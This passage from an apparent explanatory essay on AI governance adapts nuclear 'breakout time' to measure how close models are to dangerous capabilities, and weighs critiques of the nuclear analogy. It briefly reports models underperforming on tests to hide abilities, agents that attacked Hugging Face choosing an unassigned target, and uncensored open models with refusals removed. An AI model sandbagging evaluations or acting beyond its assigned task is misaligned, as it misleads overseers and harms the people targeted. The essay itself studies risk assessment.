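| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | OpenAI's High threshold | Not reached with OpenAI's methods |
| Filtered language model, 6.9 billion | An unfiltered model's biology knowledge | About 305 million tokens, or under $100 |
| Filtered and suppressed language model, 1 billion | An unfiltered model's skill at predicting medical text | 2.09 million tokens |
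| Filtered protein model, 3 billion | An unfiltered model's performance on viral proteins | $47 to $79 |

Only the first row has an endpoint that someone has defined as dangerous. The other rows measure the distance to an unfiltered model, which may be harmless. The unfiltered language model in *Deep Ignorance* scored only about 50 percent on a four-choice biology test. Maiwald and colleagues state that their scores are proxies and that no benchmark yet connects them to biological risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how to choose training data and how to test under realistic tampering among the field's unsolved problems.

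### Why the distance can fall suddenly

Analysts can calculate how quickly a state enriching uranium is getting closer to a bomb. A model can get closer to a dangerous capability much more abruptly, especially if it already has the underlying ability and needs only a little help to use it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to distinguish drawing out an existing ability from teaching a new one. They measure how badly the model predicts each correct answer before it trains on that answer. The unit is the bit. A miss of one bit means that the model gave the correct answer a probability of one half, and each additional bit halves that probability. The measure adds up how much worse these predictions were than those of the finished model:

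EDL = (m₁ − L) + (m₂ − L) + … + (mₙ − L)

Here m₁ is the miss on the first answer, m₂ is the miss on the second, and so on. L is the finished model's average miss on new questions. EDL, or excess description length, estimates how much useful information the model absorbed in training.

Suppose two models each train on eight answers. Model A misses the first by 8 bits and the other seven by 1 bit each. Model B misses the first by 8 bits, the second by 7, and so on down to 1. Both finish with an average miss of 1 bit. The misses above that final level add up to 7 bits for A and 28 for B. The models looked equally incapable before training, but A reached its final level after a single example, which suggests that it already had most of the ability.

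This distinction is useful to an evaluator because someone with very little data or money may be able to bring out a latent ability. But the paper develops its theory with simplified examples, and the result depends on the training method. An evaluator also has to train the model to calculate the measure. It can explain why a model turned out to be close to a capability, but it cannot replace trying to train the model to reach that capability.

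A model's success rate on a task with many steps can also rise suddenly, even if the model improves gradually. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and the model completes each independently 80 percent of the time, it finishes the whole task 11 percent of the time. If the rate for each step rises to 95 percent, the overall rate rises to 60 percent. If the threshold were 50 percent, the model would go from well below it to above it, although none of its individual skills had changed dramatically. Evaluators can make such a rise less surprising by reporting success on each step as well as on the whole task.

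### Where the terms of breakout time fail

Each part of the nuclear calculation has a rough counterpart for AI, but none carries over intact.

| Nuclear term | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | A success rate on a harmful task | No agreed figure |
| Stock of enriched uranium | The starting model | People can copy it |
| Separative work | Further training, tools and practice | No formula for the minimum |
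| Centrifuge output | The actor's skill, data and chips | A new method can help everyone at once |
| Inspectors' measurements | Test results | The score can depend on how the model behaves |
| The state's decision | A decision by a user, a developer or the model | More than one possible decision-maker |

The most basic problem is that AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. Experts dispute the agency's figure of 25 kilograms, but it lets them compare estimates and see how much of a disagreement comes from the figure itself. AI researchers choose a new endpoint for almost every study. Governments could agree on a standard task and success rate, even though the standard would be imperfect. It would probably go out of date faster than the nuclear figure, because defenses against cyberattacks change and a published test may end up in a model's training data.

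The distance to a dangerous capability is already shorter for some open models. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have published "uncensored" versions of many of them, so an attacker may not have to do any work to stop the refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Releasing an open model could therefore also reduce the distance for a closed model.

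Counting chips would not reveal most of this work. Restoring the largest protein model took 12 to 20 hours on a single advanced chip, far too little to be detected by the controls on large training runs that Scher and Thiergart discuss. Like enrichment for a bomb, the release of an open model's weights is the last stage that outsiders can easily see, so the developer needs to estimate how far the model is from a dangerous capability before releasing it.

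It is harder to tell whose intentions matter with AI than in the nuclear case, where outsiders know who makes the decision even if the government is divided. A developer decides what to train and a user decides what to ask, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face chose a target that nobody had assigned to them. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, nuclear security ultimately means controlling people, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. The definition of distance can account for this by treating the model as one of the actors, and the computers and accounts it can reach as its resources. The developer would then have to estimate both what the model could do for a user and what it might do without instructions.

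A model may do worse on a test than it is able to, whereas the weight of uranium on an inspector's scale doesn't depend on the consequences of the measurement. The refusals that gave gpt-oss its zero were easy to recognize. A plausible wrong answer would be much harder to interpret, because the model could either lack the ability or have been trained to hide it. Further training on a few correct answers might quickly bring back a hidden ability, but a failed attempt would not prove that the ability was absent.

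### The case against the nuclear analogy

Many specialists think comparing AI with nuclear technology does more harm than good. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy. It has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium or plutonium that a group of governments could withhold, since even advanced chips get smuggled and better methods reduce the need for them. Its value also rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't.

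Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, emphasize how widely AI development has spread. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable AI models and governments produced two. They concede that AI and nuclear technology both depend on finite physical inputs, chips and fissile material respectively. But they argue that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military use that AI lacks, because the same AI system could help discover a medicine or a nerve agent. They also point out that nobody can recall a model after its release.

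Other critics doubt that governments could observe AI progress well enough to act on it. American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, yet some senior US officials still did not believe it had happened, according to the Modern War Institute essay. The arrival of an AI system that surpassed people in every field would probably leave no such trace. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises a similar objection to a proposal that rival states deter each other from building such systems by threatening sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them.

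These are strong arguments against copying the institutions of nuclear control, but weaker ones against comparing how analysts judge whether someone has a capability they have not shown. An evaluator can learn from the mistakes in estimates of Iraq's or Iran's program without believing that an agency like the IAEA could control AI. Hatz (2025) supports this limited use in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent. She concludes that the precedent can provide concepts and warnings about approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if the technologies are not closely alike.

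Her defense is a little too generous, because she counts learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI as a lesson. Hardly any comparison could fail by that standard. A stricter test is whether the comparison improves a particular judgment about a model. Naming the actor and the endpoint passes this test, because two evaluators who don't name them could agree on every fact and still disagree about the imaginary model's distance by a factor of 20.

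Two of the critics' contrasts also look weaker when AI is compared with nuclear latency instead of finished weapons. The first is that a country either has the bomb or does not, which is true of countries with established arsenals but does not describe Israel in 1968 or India in the early 1990s. The second is the line between civil and military technology, which is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest, since Japan reprocesses plutonium in a civilian program and could use it in weapons. Nuclear analysts had to judge capacities that developed gradually and had both civilian and military uses, and AI models are hard to judge for the same reasons.

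The objection about observation also applies to AI models, because nobody can attribute a capability to a model without evidence. It is weakest when a developer examines its own model, which it can test repeatedly, train further and compare with earlier versions. The objection applies most strongly to a secret model in another country, because outsiders may not know that the model exists, and then they cannot estimate how far it is from a dangerous capability.
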